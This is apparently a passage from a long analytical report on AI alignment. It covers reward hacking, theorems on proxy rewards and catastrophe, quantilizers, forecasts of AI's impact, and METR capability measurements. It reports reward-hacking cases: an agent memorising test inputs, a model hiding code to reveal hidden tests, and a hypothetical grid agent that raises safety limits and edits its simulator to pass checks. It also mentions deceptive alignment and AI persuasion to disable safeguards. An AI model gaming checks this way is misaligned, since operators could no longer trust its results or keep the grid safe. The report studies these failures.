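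Extra data adds little to the gain because the gain depends on the logarithm of *M*. If the formula held exactly, doubling the gain would require four times the logarithm, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. The experiment supports the formula's general shape better than its exact form, because plain log *M* fitted the results for the smallest proxy models almost as well. The judge was also another AI model, not a person, and Aouad and colleagues say they would like to test the formula with human preferences.

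True reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which it rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. A proxy can even be wrong about every answer and do no harm. If it scores every answer ten points too high, it still ranks them correctly, so the top-scoring answer is still the best one.

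Other proxies fail very quickly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal reasoning model against a flawed reward lowered its accuracy by 43 percentage points on 320 test questions. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers looked more like a lawyer's work as they became less accurate, because they were longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon.

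Tests of finished AI agents give more mixed results on capability. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not a second set that combined the same features. Every model could pass the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

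But the gap grew with program length. In the worse runs (the 90th percentile), it increased by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Giving the agents more time to search for solutions did not reliably close it.

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. This is sometimes clearly right, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But a weak model can also fail the hidden tests because it lacks the skill to write a good database. So the smaller gap in stronger models may partly reflect greater skill rather than better behaviour.

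The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which looks for exploits directly, found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 86% and 88% of their tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this comparison as suggestive evidence that the reinforcement learning caused the difference, and warns against drawing conclusions about model size from such rates. A model that does well on one benchmark may still behave badly elsewhere.

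*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in games and found that most cheated more as the games got harder. A more capable AI might therefore cheat less on any given task but just as often overall, because people give it harder work.

None of these tests measures how much harm an exploit would do. An AI that cheats once a year while running a power grid may be far more dangerous than one that cheats every day on homework problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, argues that the worst failures are hard to observe in weaker systems. One reason is deceptive alignment. Another is that an optimiser may not produce an agent that works against its overseers until the optimiser is powerful enough.

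### Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's model of catastrophe

Most of these failures have been harmless, and developers could usually fix the reward once they noticed the problem. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when optimising a proxy would lead to disaster.

In their model, a designer gives an agent a reward function that scores outcomes. An outcome is the full sequence of the agent's observations, such as all the requests, data and logs that a coding agent will ever see. The true reward is how much the designer values each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is too complicated to write down, so the agent receives a proxy reward instead. After the designer fixes the proxy, the agent learns perfectly how its environment works and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward.

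Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the result with two baselines:

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They illustrate it with an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there. It is useless but does hardly any harm, so this is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.
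- **Primordial value** is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants, even if the designer picks the best such function. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. This value is close to zero in the cases they have in mind.

They then choose a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any expected performance below it catastrophic. If the threshold is close to the contemporary value, even an AI that makes things slightly worse counts as catastrophic. "Catastrophic" has its usual meaning only when the threshold is low enough that falling below it would be a disaster.

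Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps its current grid. Random changes are also unlikely to do much damage, because the agent would need some skill to get the utility to accept them.

Now suppose the agent is extremely capable, and its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading exceeds a set limit. The agent raises the limits to reduce shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score improves while the grid gets closer to a catastrophic blackout. The utility could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many tricks to list in advance.

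### How much would a designer have to specify?

Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information that a proxy must contain to be safe. In slightly simplified notation,

*I* ≥ *D*/*p*

with

*D* = *T* log₂(*T*/*m*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *m*))

The symbols mean the following:

- *I* is the information about the true reward that the proxy contains, in bits.
- *T* is the safety threshold.
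- *m* is the baseline term, equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.
- *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *T* and one that lands heads with probability *m*. It is roughly proportional to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.
- *p* is attainability, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the outcome with the highest chance.

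If the proxy contains less information than this, the agent's expected performance is below the safety threshold.

Dividing by *p* has a large effect because the designer has to write the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. Similarly, if a shop stocks only one product in a thousand, a shopping list written without knowing which ones needs about a thousand suitable products before the shopper can expect to find one in stock.

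Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion. Then

*D* = 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

and dividing by one in a billion gives about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes. That is less than many films take up. It would be a lot of human judgement, since an answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most one bit. But ten thousand people answering a question every ten seconds during working hours could supply it in about four months, which a large AI company could afford.

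Marklund and colleagues assume much larger inputs, so they conclude that the amount of information needed would be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe. They also suggest that the designer would need to list millions or billions of outcomes, because any one of them is very unlikely to be attainable. The total would then be millions or billions of terabytes.

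To get such a total from the formula, the baseline term has to be almost unimaginably small. With the threshold still at 0.5, the bound changes as follows:

| Baseline term *m* | Attainability *p* | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| one in a trillion | one in a billion | 2.4 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | one in a million | 1 million terabytes |
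| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | one in a billion | 1 billion terabytes |

Written out, the baseline term in the last two rows would have nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. A value this small is plausible because nearly every possible terabyte of data is random noise, and a grid whose logs were random noise would not be working.

But a designer doesn't have to describe an outcome completely to pick out a safe one. If half of all possible outcomes were safe, a single bit would be enough. The designer would need terabytes only if safe outcomes are as rare as the table's last two rows imply, and Marklund and colleagues don't measure how rare they are.

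### Testing the assumptions

Several of the model's assumptions may make safe outcomes harder to specify than they are in reality. One is that the outcomes an agent can attain are unrelated to the ones people want. Physics rules out most outcomes that are random noise, and people may find a much larger share of the remaining outcomes acceptable.

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout on Monday would be terrible reveals nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Real systems generalise from one case to another, and reward models are trained on examples precisely so that they can score answers nobody has judged.

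Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and offer Theorem 2, which applies to outcomes sorted into known groups. All the outcomes in a group have the same true reward, but knowing one group's reward reveals nothing about another's. The formula is the same, except that *p* is now the chance of attaining any outcome in a group instead of one particular outcome. This chance is usually higher, so less information should be necessary.

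They argue that the difference may be small. If the environment is deterministic and the agent can attain either every outcome in a group or none of them, the group is no easier to attain than a single member. They make this strong assumption to simplify the analysis. The number of groups also limits how bad the problem can be. If a grid's possible futures fell into a million known groups, each entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the utility could label them all with a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The total becomes impractically large only if there are an enormous number of groups and judging one doesn't help with the others.

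Real generalisation is messier than either theorem assumes. The agent that went to the coin's old position had generalised from its training, but wrongly. A reward model may likewise be right about nearly all ordinary outcomes and wrong about the strange ones that a powerful optimiser would look for. So generalisation makes the problem much smaller than Theorem 1 implies, but nobody has shown that it eliminates it.

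The agent in the model is also a perfect maximiser that knows its environment completely. Developers usually give today's AI systems a limited amount of training, then fix their internal settings and release them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly maximising any reward while people use it. It may still behave as if it were, and they leave the question of when these systems are safe to future research. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from a modern AI company is therefore about the objectives, not the systems trained on them.

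Finally, the reward in the model depends only on outcomes, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI that is rewarded directly for its actions, such as imitating what a careful engineer would do. Marklund and colleagues reply that people want superintelligence for things they don't know how to do themselves, such as curing cancer, and that this requires rewarding results.

Theorem 1 compares an agent that knows nothing about its environment with one that knows everything about it. Even with all its assumptions, it doesn't estimate the impact threshold between these extremes at which the danger begins. It does support one part of the first camp's argument, that a very powerful optimiser with a fixed goal could be dangerous even when a weaker one with the same goal is harmless.

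### The useful range between too little and too much

Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is about agents in between. The agent now chooses its behaviour to maximise

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from harmless starting behaviour)

where *λ* is the optimisation pressure. When *λ* is close to zero, the agent hardly changes its starting behaviour. When *λ* is very large, it becomes nearly a full maximiser.

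The theorem applies whenever some of the harmless starting behaviours might turn out better than others. In that case, for any limit on how much information a proxy may contain, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive *λ* let the agent do better on average than the contemporary value. A suitably limited AI with a flawed goal can therefore be better than no AI.

This is less practical than it sounds. In the proof, Marklund and colleagues make the proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise, which a real designer can't do without knowing the true reward. They show that performance improves when *λ* first rises above zero. The theorem doesn't include a minimum improvement or a method for finding the best *λ*, so the useful range could be very narrow.

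Developers have to find that range by experiment. They commonly stop training early or penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the true score. Both methods need a reliable way to tell when the true score has started to fall. The legal model's developers could compare its output with correct answers, but nobody has a set of correct answers for how to run a country's economy.

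Limiting an AI's capability also limits what it can achieve, so Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want. It could learn from a designer who watches it work and corrects it, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from its surroundings.

This might greatly reduce the information needed, because the designer would no longer have to plan for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, a baseline term of 0.01 in the simplest version of the model. An agent that already knew which outcomes it could attain would need to ask about only a hundred of them, on average, to find a safe one, whereas a designer who had to specify everything in advance would need the 2.3 billion bits.

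The agent has to ask before it acts, though, and people have to be able to judge the answer. Human feedback has sometimes taught AI systems to convince evaluators rather than to be right, and an agent that keeps asking for feedback has more chances to do this. Marklund and colleagues have not proved that continuous learning would avoid catastrophe, and they list whether it would as a question for further work.

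### Quantilizers

Another way to limit optimisation is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as imitating a person. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the top thousandth.

*Embedded Agency* compares this to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple, but someone who searches for the apple with the highest score might pick the rotten one every time, if whatever made it rotten also raised its score.

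A quantilizer's main attraction is that it limits the damage even if the proxy is completely wrong. By the formal definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does. Therefore, for any kind of harm,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base behaviour)/*q*

Suppose the staff of a power grid make a plan every evening, and one plan in a million causes a disastrous blackout. If a quantilizer with *q* set to one in a thousand chose the plans instead, the chance of a blackout each evening would be at most one in a thousand. In the worst case, the plans that cause blackouts are all among the cheapest, so the proxy ranks them at the top and a full maximiser might choose one every evening.

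The guarantee weakens as the quantilizer makes more plans. If it makes a new one every evening, the limit on its expected number of blackouts reaches one after a thousand evenings, or less than three years. With the staff in charge, a blackout would probably happen about once in 2,700 years. A smaller *q* produces plans with higher proxy scores but weakens the guarantee further. If *q* is one in a million, the guarantee is worthless even for a single evening.

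It also depends on the base behaviour being safe. Embedded Agency asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. People's past behaviour is one possible source, but it may not be safe when an AI faces situations those people never faced, or acts much more often than they did.

Cross and colleagues recommend quantilizers as one way to make powerful AI easier to correct. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilizers will perform too poorly to be worth using, because they restrict an AI's planning on every task, even safe ones. It also discusses training an AI to look only a short way ahead, which prevented some kinds of multi-step cheating in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

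A quantilizer is useful only when ordinary behaviour already includes some good plans. This may well be true of running a power grid, where engineers often find a cheap and safe schedule. But a quantilizer is a poor answer to Yudkowsky's open problem of designing a limited AI that could still do something decisive. If a person would come up with the necessary plan only once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* set to one in a thousand would choose it at most once in a billion attempts.

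## How large AI's effect on the world is likely to be

Limiting or aligning an AI system is worthwhile only if the system would otherwise have enough influence to do serious harm. Forecasts of AI's influence range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a century of technological progress in one decade.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates where AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. He applies this distinction to what he calls the superintelligence perspective. People who hold it expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years. They think this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that these systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

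Williams is sceptical, but he points out that the best arguments against this view are about speed and scale. Sceptics such as Narayanan also expect AI to do more of the work of developing AI, become more capable and change society a great deal, but they expect this to take much longer.

The speed of AI's effects is also different from their scale. An economy that grew by 20% a year would be about six times as large after a decade, while one that grew by 2% a year would take 92 years to reach the same size. Slower change would therefore mostly affect how much time alignment researchers have. Expecting AI's effects to level off is a better reason to think it will never reach the impact threshold.

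Williams thinks that people who expected fast progress in AI capabilities have forecast more accurately so far. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. He also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that others have since verified it.

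Arbital had used that problem as an example of something an AI could solve without changing humanity's situation. The proof may be the most important advance in mathematics for a century, as Williams says, but hospitals and power grids run as they did before. So evidence about what AI can do isn't enough to show how much it will change the world.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise US productivity over ten years. His basic formula is

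productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average saving per task

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy. He assumed that firms could profitably use it for about 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writing and customer service tools suggested that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by about 27%. Because labour is only part of the cost, the total saving on them would be about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu then reduced this to a little over 0.5% because the experiments had involved fairly easy tasks.

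The result is small because the inputs are small. If AI cut the cost of half of all tasks by 60%, the same formula would give a gain of 30%, but the formula is an approximation for small changes and becomes unreliable for changes this large.

The inputs to Acemoglu's estimate are now out of date. The experiments he relied on tested early chatbots, which could draft a letter but couldn't work on a problem for hours. He also left out major scientific discoveries because he didn't expect AI to produce them within ten years.

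But his method still separates how many tasks AI affects from how much it saves on each, which people often confuse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults said they used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that automating a task makes it cheaper, so it becomes a smaller part of the economy. People then move to work that machines can't yet do, including jobs that don't exist today. For example, if AI made legal research almost free, law firms would charge less for it and more for advice and negotiation. Further improvements in legal research tools would then save clients very little. So Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a large part of the economy to become automated all at once.

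### Growth that feeds on itself

AI could make the economy grow much faster by removing the limit that a shortage of workers places on it. Tom Davidson set out this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate for the world economy.

Today, a company that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets much less than twice the output. In a standard economic model in which machines account for 40% of production, its output rises by only about 32%. Companies can use profits to buy more machines, but they can't produce more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the one before.

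AI that could do any job would change this because companies could buy more of it. They could spend their profits on computers and robots, use these to produce more, and reinvest the extra profits. Suppose that each year, a dollar's worth of machines and AI produces 50 cents of output, the owners reinvest 40% of that output, and 5% of the equipment wears out. The stock of equipment and its output would then both grow by 15% a year.

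That is fast but steady. For growth to keep accelerating, the technology has to improve as well. It might if AI did the research, because better AI would then be better at improving AI. But research usually gets harder as people use up the easier ideas, and this could slow progress more than the improved AI speeds it up.

Suppose AI research takes a year to double the efficiency of AI systems. If each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years and make the systems roughly a thousand times as efficient. If each takes 25% longer, ten doublings take about 33 years. AI is helping to improve itself in both cases. So showing that AI speeds up AI research, as several recent reports do, isn't enough to show that progress will explode.

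### How one slow task limits the total

The main reply to this argument is that work has bottlenecks. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with five years of design and laboratory testing followed by five years of trials on patients. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the drug takes five and a half years, and even a thousandfold speedup only brings that down to just over five. No improvement in the first part can make the whole project more than twice as fast.

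Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

where *f* is the share of the original time that goes to work AI can accelerate, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes that work. In the drug example, *f* is 0.5, so the limit is 2. If *f* were 0.9, the limit would be 10, and if it were 0.99, the limit would be 100.

AI could therefore have very large effects despite bottlenecks if it can do nearly everything. People can also work around bottlenecks. A company with cheap, excellent drug designs could test many at once, so it would produce more drugs even if each took just as long. And a task that slows everything down is an obvious one to automate next.

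Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples are tasks that have to be slow for safety reasons. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect more data, but this took over two decades because a mistake could kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress where knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, such as medical treatments and economic policies.

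This argument is strong for drugs and cars but weaker for AI research, since most of that takes place on computers and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that a shortage of computing power could also hold them back.

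### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives them software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

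*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Williams, horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

The recent figures are very imprecise because METR was running out of hard enough tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR put the time horizon of its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, but The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. One more success would raise the success rate on these tasks by 20 percentage points.

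Cheating makes a model's abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts, so METR was partly measuring how well the model could get around the test.

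The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR had used better programmers for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

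Even a reliable trend may not measure general ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale exists on which every step represents the same improvement. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might require a small improvement, while going from one-month to two-month tasks might require a large one, or the reverse. An exponential rise in the time horizon therefore doesn't show that intelligence is rising exponentially.

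Critics also object to the 50% standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, says reliability is AI's main weakness, and a system can do well by this measure while failing half the time. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only about 4 hours. A company might use an agent that fails half the time if it can easily check the results, but such an agent would be too unreliable to run a power grid.

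The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and mistakes rarely have severe consequences. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

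In November 2026, METR tried to fill this gap by updating its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

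### Benchmarks and real work

Google and OpenAI have published figures on how well AI handles the tasks their own staff give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used these figures to estimate 80% time horizons for real work of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI was using.

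Naam compared these horizons with those expected from METR's tests, given the models' strength. The expected horizons were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring task length. METR times generally skilled programmers, but an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times as fast. If this explained a tenfold difference at OpenAI, a factor of about three would remain unexplained, perhaps because real tasks are messier.

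A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, so if the real-work horizon doubled every four months, it would reach today's predicted level in less than two years. Naam's more important claim is that it is growing much more slowly. But he has only a few months of data from one company, and staff may be giving AI harder work as it improves. His figures are good evidence that METR's horizons exaggerate what companies can safely delegate today, but much weaker evidence about how quickly that will change.

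### AI's part in AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI chose the tasks and judged its own agents' results.

The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Uneven performance like this creates bottlenecks, because a researcher who no longer has to watch a model train still has to wait for that code.

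In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models, though one said an agent had suggested important ones. The typical researcher's use of agents reached about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That shows the agents are heavily used, but as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out, more activity doesn't establish that science is moving faster.

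METR, an outside organization, studied this more directly by examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

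Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but stressed that the figure was very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, making the later rate look more impressive.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, with the company's best internal model making them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these quick polls very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, they wouldn't contradict the figure for the company. If AI made half of Anthropic's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about 1.85 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

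Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about one of the most important measurements in the field.

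There are other explanations for the acceleration. Naam says Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but that doesn't rule out other spending, such as on staff, data and smaller experiments.

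OpenAI's results suggest less acceleration than the near doubling at Anthropic. iXBT reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, though the periods and versions of the index differ.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's report as a sign that time is running out. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. At this stage, its estimate also can't distinguish an explosion, which requires each doubling to take less time than the last, from a one-off doubling of the rate of progress.

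Another METR test compares the cost of improvements made by people and by AI. The agents had to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had been competing for two years. Each 1% improvement took people roughly $2,500 worth of work, although METR considers this figure very uncertain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents were better value than people only for budgets up to a limit between $0 and $3,300, depending on the agent's model.

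The volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so they had found the easy improvements before the agents started. This makes the test hard but relevant, because AI will also have to find harder improvements to keep improving itself.

### AI in ordinary jobs

Test scores can mislead in other professions too. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers. But in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling, and puts too little weight on the practical skills a lawyer needs. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but it is harder to test because there is no clear right answer to compare a filing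 against.

Uplift studies are more informative because they measure how much AI helps professionals with realistic work. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that these studies generally found modest benefits, with AI mostly assisting people instead of replacing them. They noted that copywriters and translators, however, had lost a substantial number of jobs. The studies tested much weaker models than today's.

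The large gains may also come late, as they did with electricity. So modest early benefits don't show whether a technology will transform the economy in another ten years or not at all.

They are an even poorer guide to the harm AI could do, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need businesses to adopt them first.

### Can AI out-persuade and out-forecast people?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that in both fields much of the outcome is unpredictable and people already perform close to the best possible level. If they are right, AI will have a smaller advantage over people in planning and politics than it has in chess.

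Tests of AI persuasion often don't measure whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which included tests of how well language models persuade people. In some of these tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI, so they had nothing to lose. In others they had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus that they could give to charity, and people often donate to charity voluntarily. The paper describes its tests as an evaluation of what the models could do, not a social science experiment.

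An AI that clearly beat trained persuaders on tests like these would cast doubt on the idea that people are close to the limit of persuasion, but it wouldn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it.

A better test would measure whether AI could persuade people to do something they had good reason to refuse and would later regret. For example, researchers could pay volunteers to guard a password, with a bonus for keeping it secret, and see whether AI or trained people were better at getting it out of them. This would be closer to what worries alignment researchers, such as an AI talking an engineer into turning off a safeguard. The stakes would still have to be low enough for the experiment to be ethical.

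The prediction is also unclear about what counts as outperforming people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. An AI that won people over by answering their objections for six hours might use no technique that a good canvasser lacks, but it would still be more persuasive in practice, and it could talk to a million people at once.

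Forecasting tournaments provide a similar partial test of the prediction that AI will not forecast geopolitical events meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, ahead of most of the people who took part. Entrants in the tournament estimate the probabilities of future events. Even first place wouldn't settle the prediction, because the tournament covers many subjects and ranks each entrant separately.

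It is also hard to say how large a lead over human forecasters would be meaningful. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a set of events each have a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster who always says 70% will still score 0.21 on average, because chance determines which events happen. Someone who says 60% will score 0.22. An AI could therefore be right about every probability and beat a good human forecaster by only 0.01.

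Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call that lead too small to matter. But a small advantage can be worth a lot to organizations that make thousands of decisions, such as trading firms and armies. To settle the prediction, AI systems and trained teams would have to forecast the same geopolitical events over several years, and both sides of the debate would have to agree beforehand on how big a difference would count.

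## Whether mistakes can still be corrected as impact grows

However large AI's effect on the world becomes, people can keep improving alignment by trial and error as long as they notice each failure and can repair the damage. Their ability to do this may matter more than the size of the effect. If the power-grid controller blacks out a region, people notice within seconds. Engineers restore the supply, and the company changes the controller's goal to include keeping spare capacity. A much weaker system could be harder to correct if nobody noticed the damage it did, or if it worked against the people trying to fix it.

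Trial and error also requires almost every failure to be survivable, because there may be many of them. If developers learn from a hundred failures, and each has a 1% chance of doing irreversible damage, the chance of avoiding such damage throughout is only about 37%.

### The attempt that has to succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will eventually become too dangerous for developers to learn from failed tests. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two periods. In the first, called Before, no AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, so researchers can survive a failed test. In the second, called After, an AI or a group of AIs could kill everyone if they preferred to. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to align AI during Before, and that the alignment has to carry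 over to After, when testing it would risk everyone's life.

They compare this to finding out whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator in a small town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. He can't order the army to intimidate parliament in the test, so it may not show what he would do once he could. Carlsmith's account of when an AI would seek power has the same implication.

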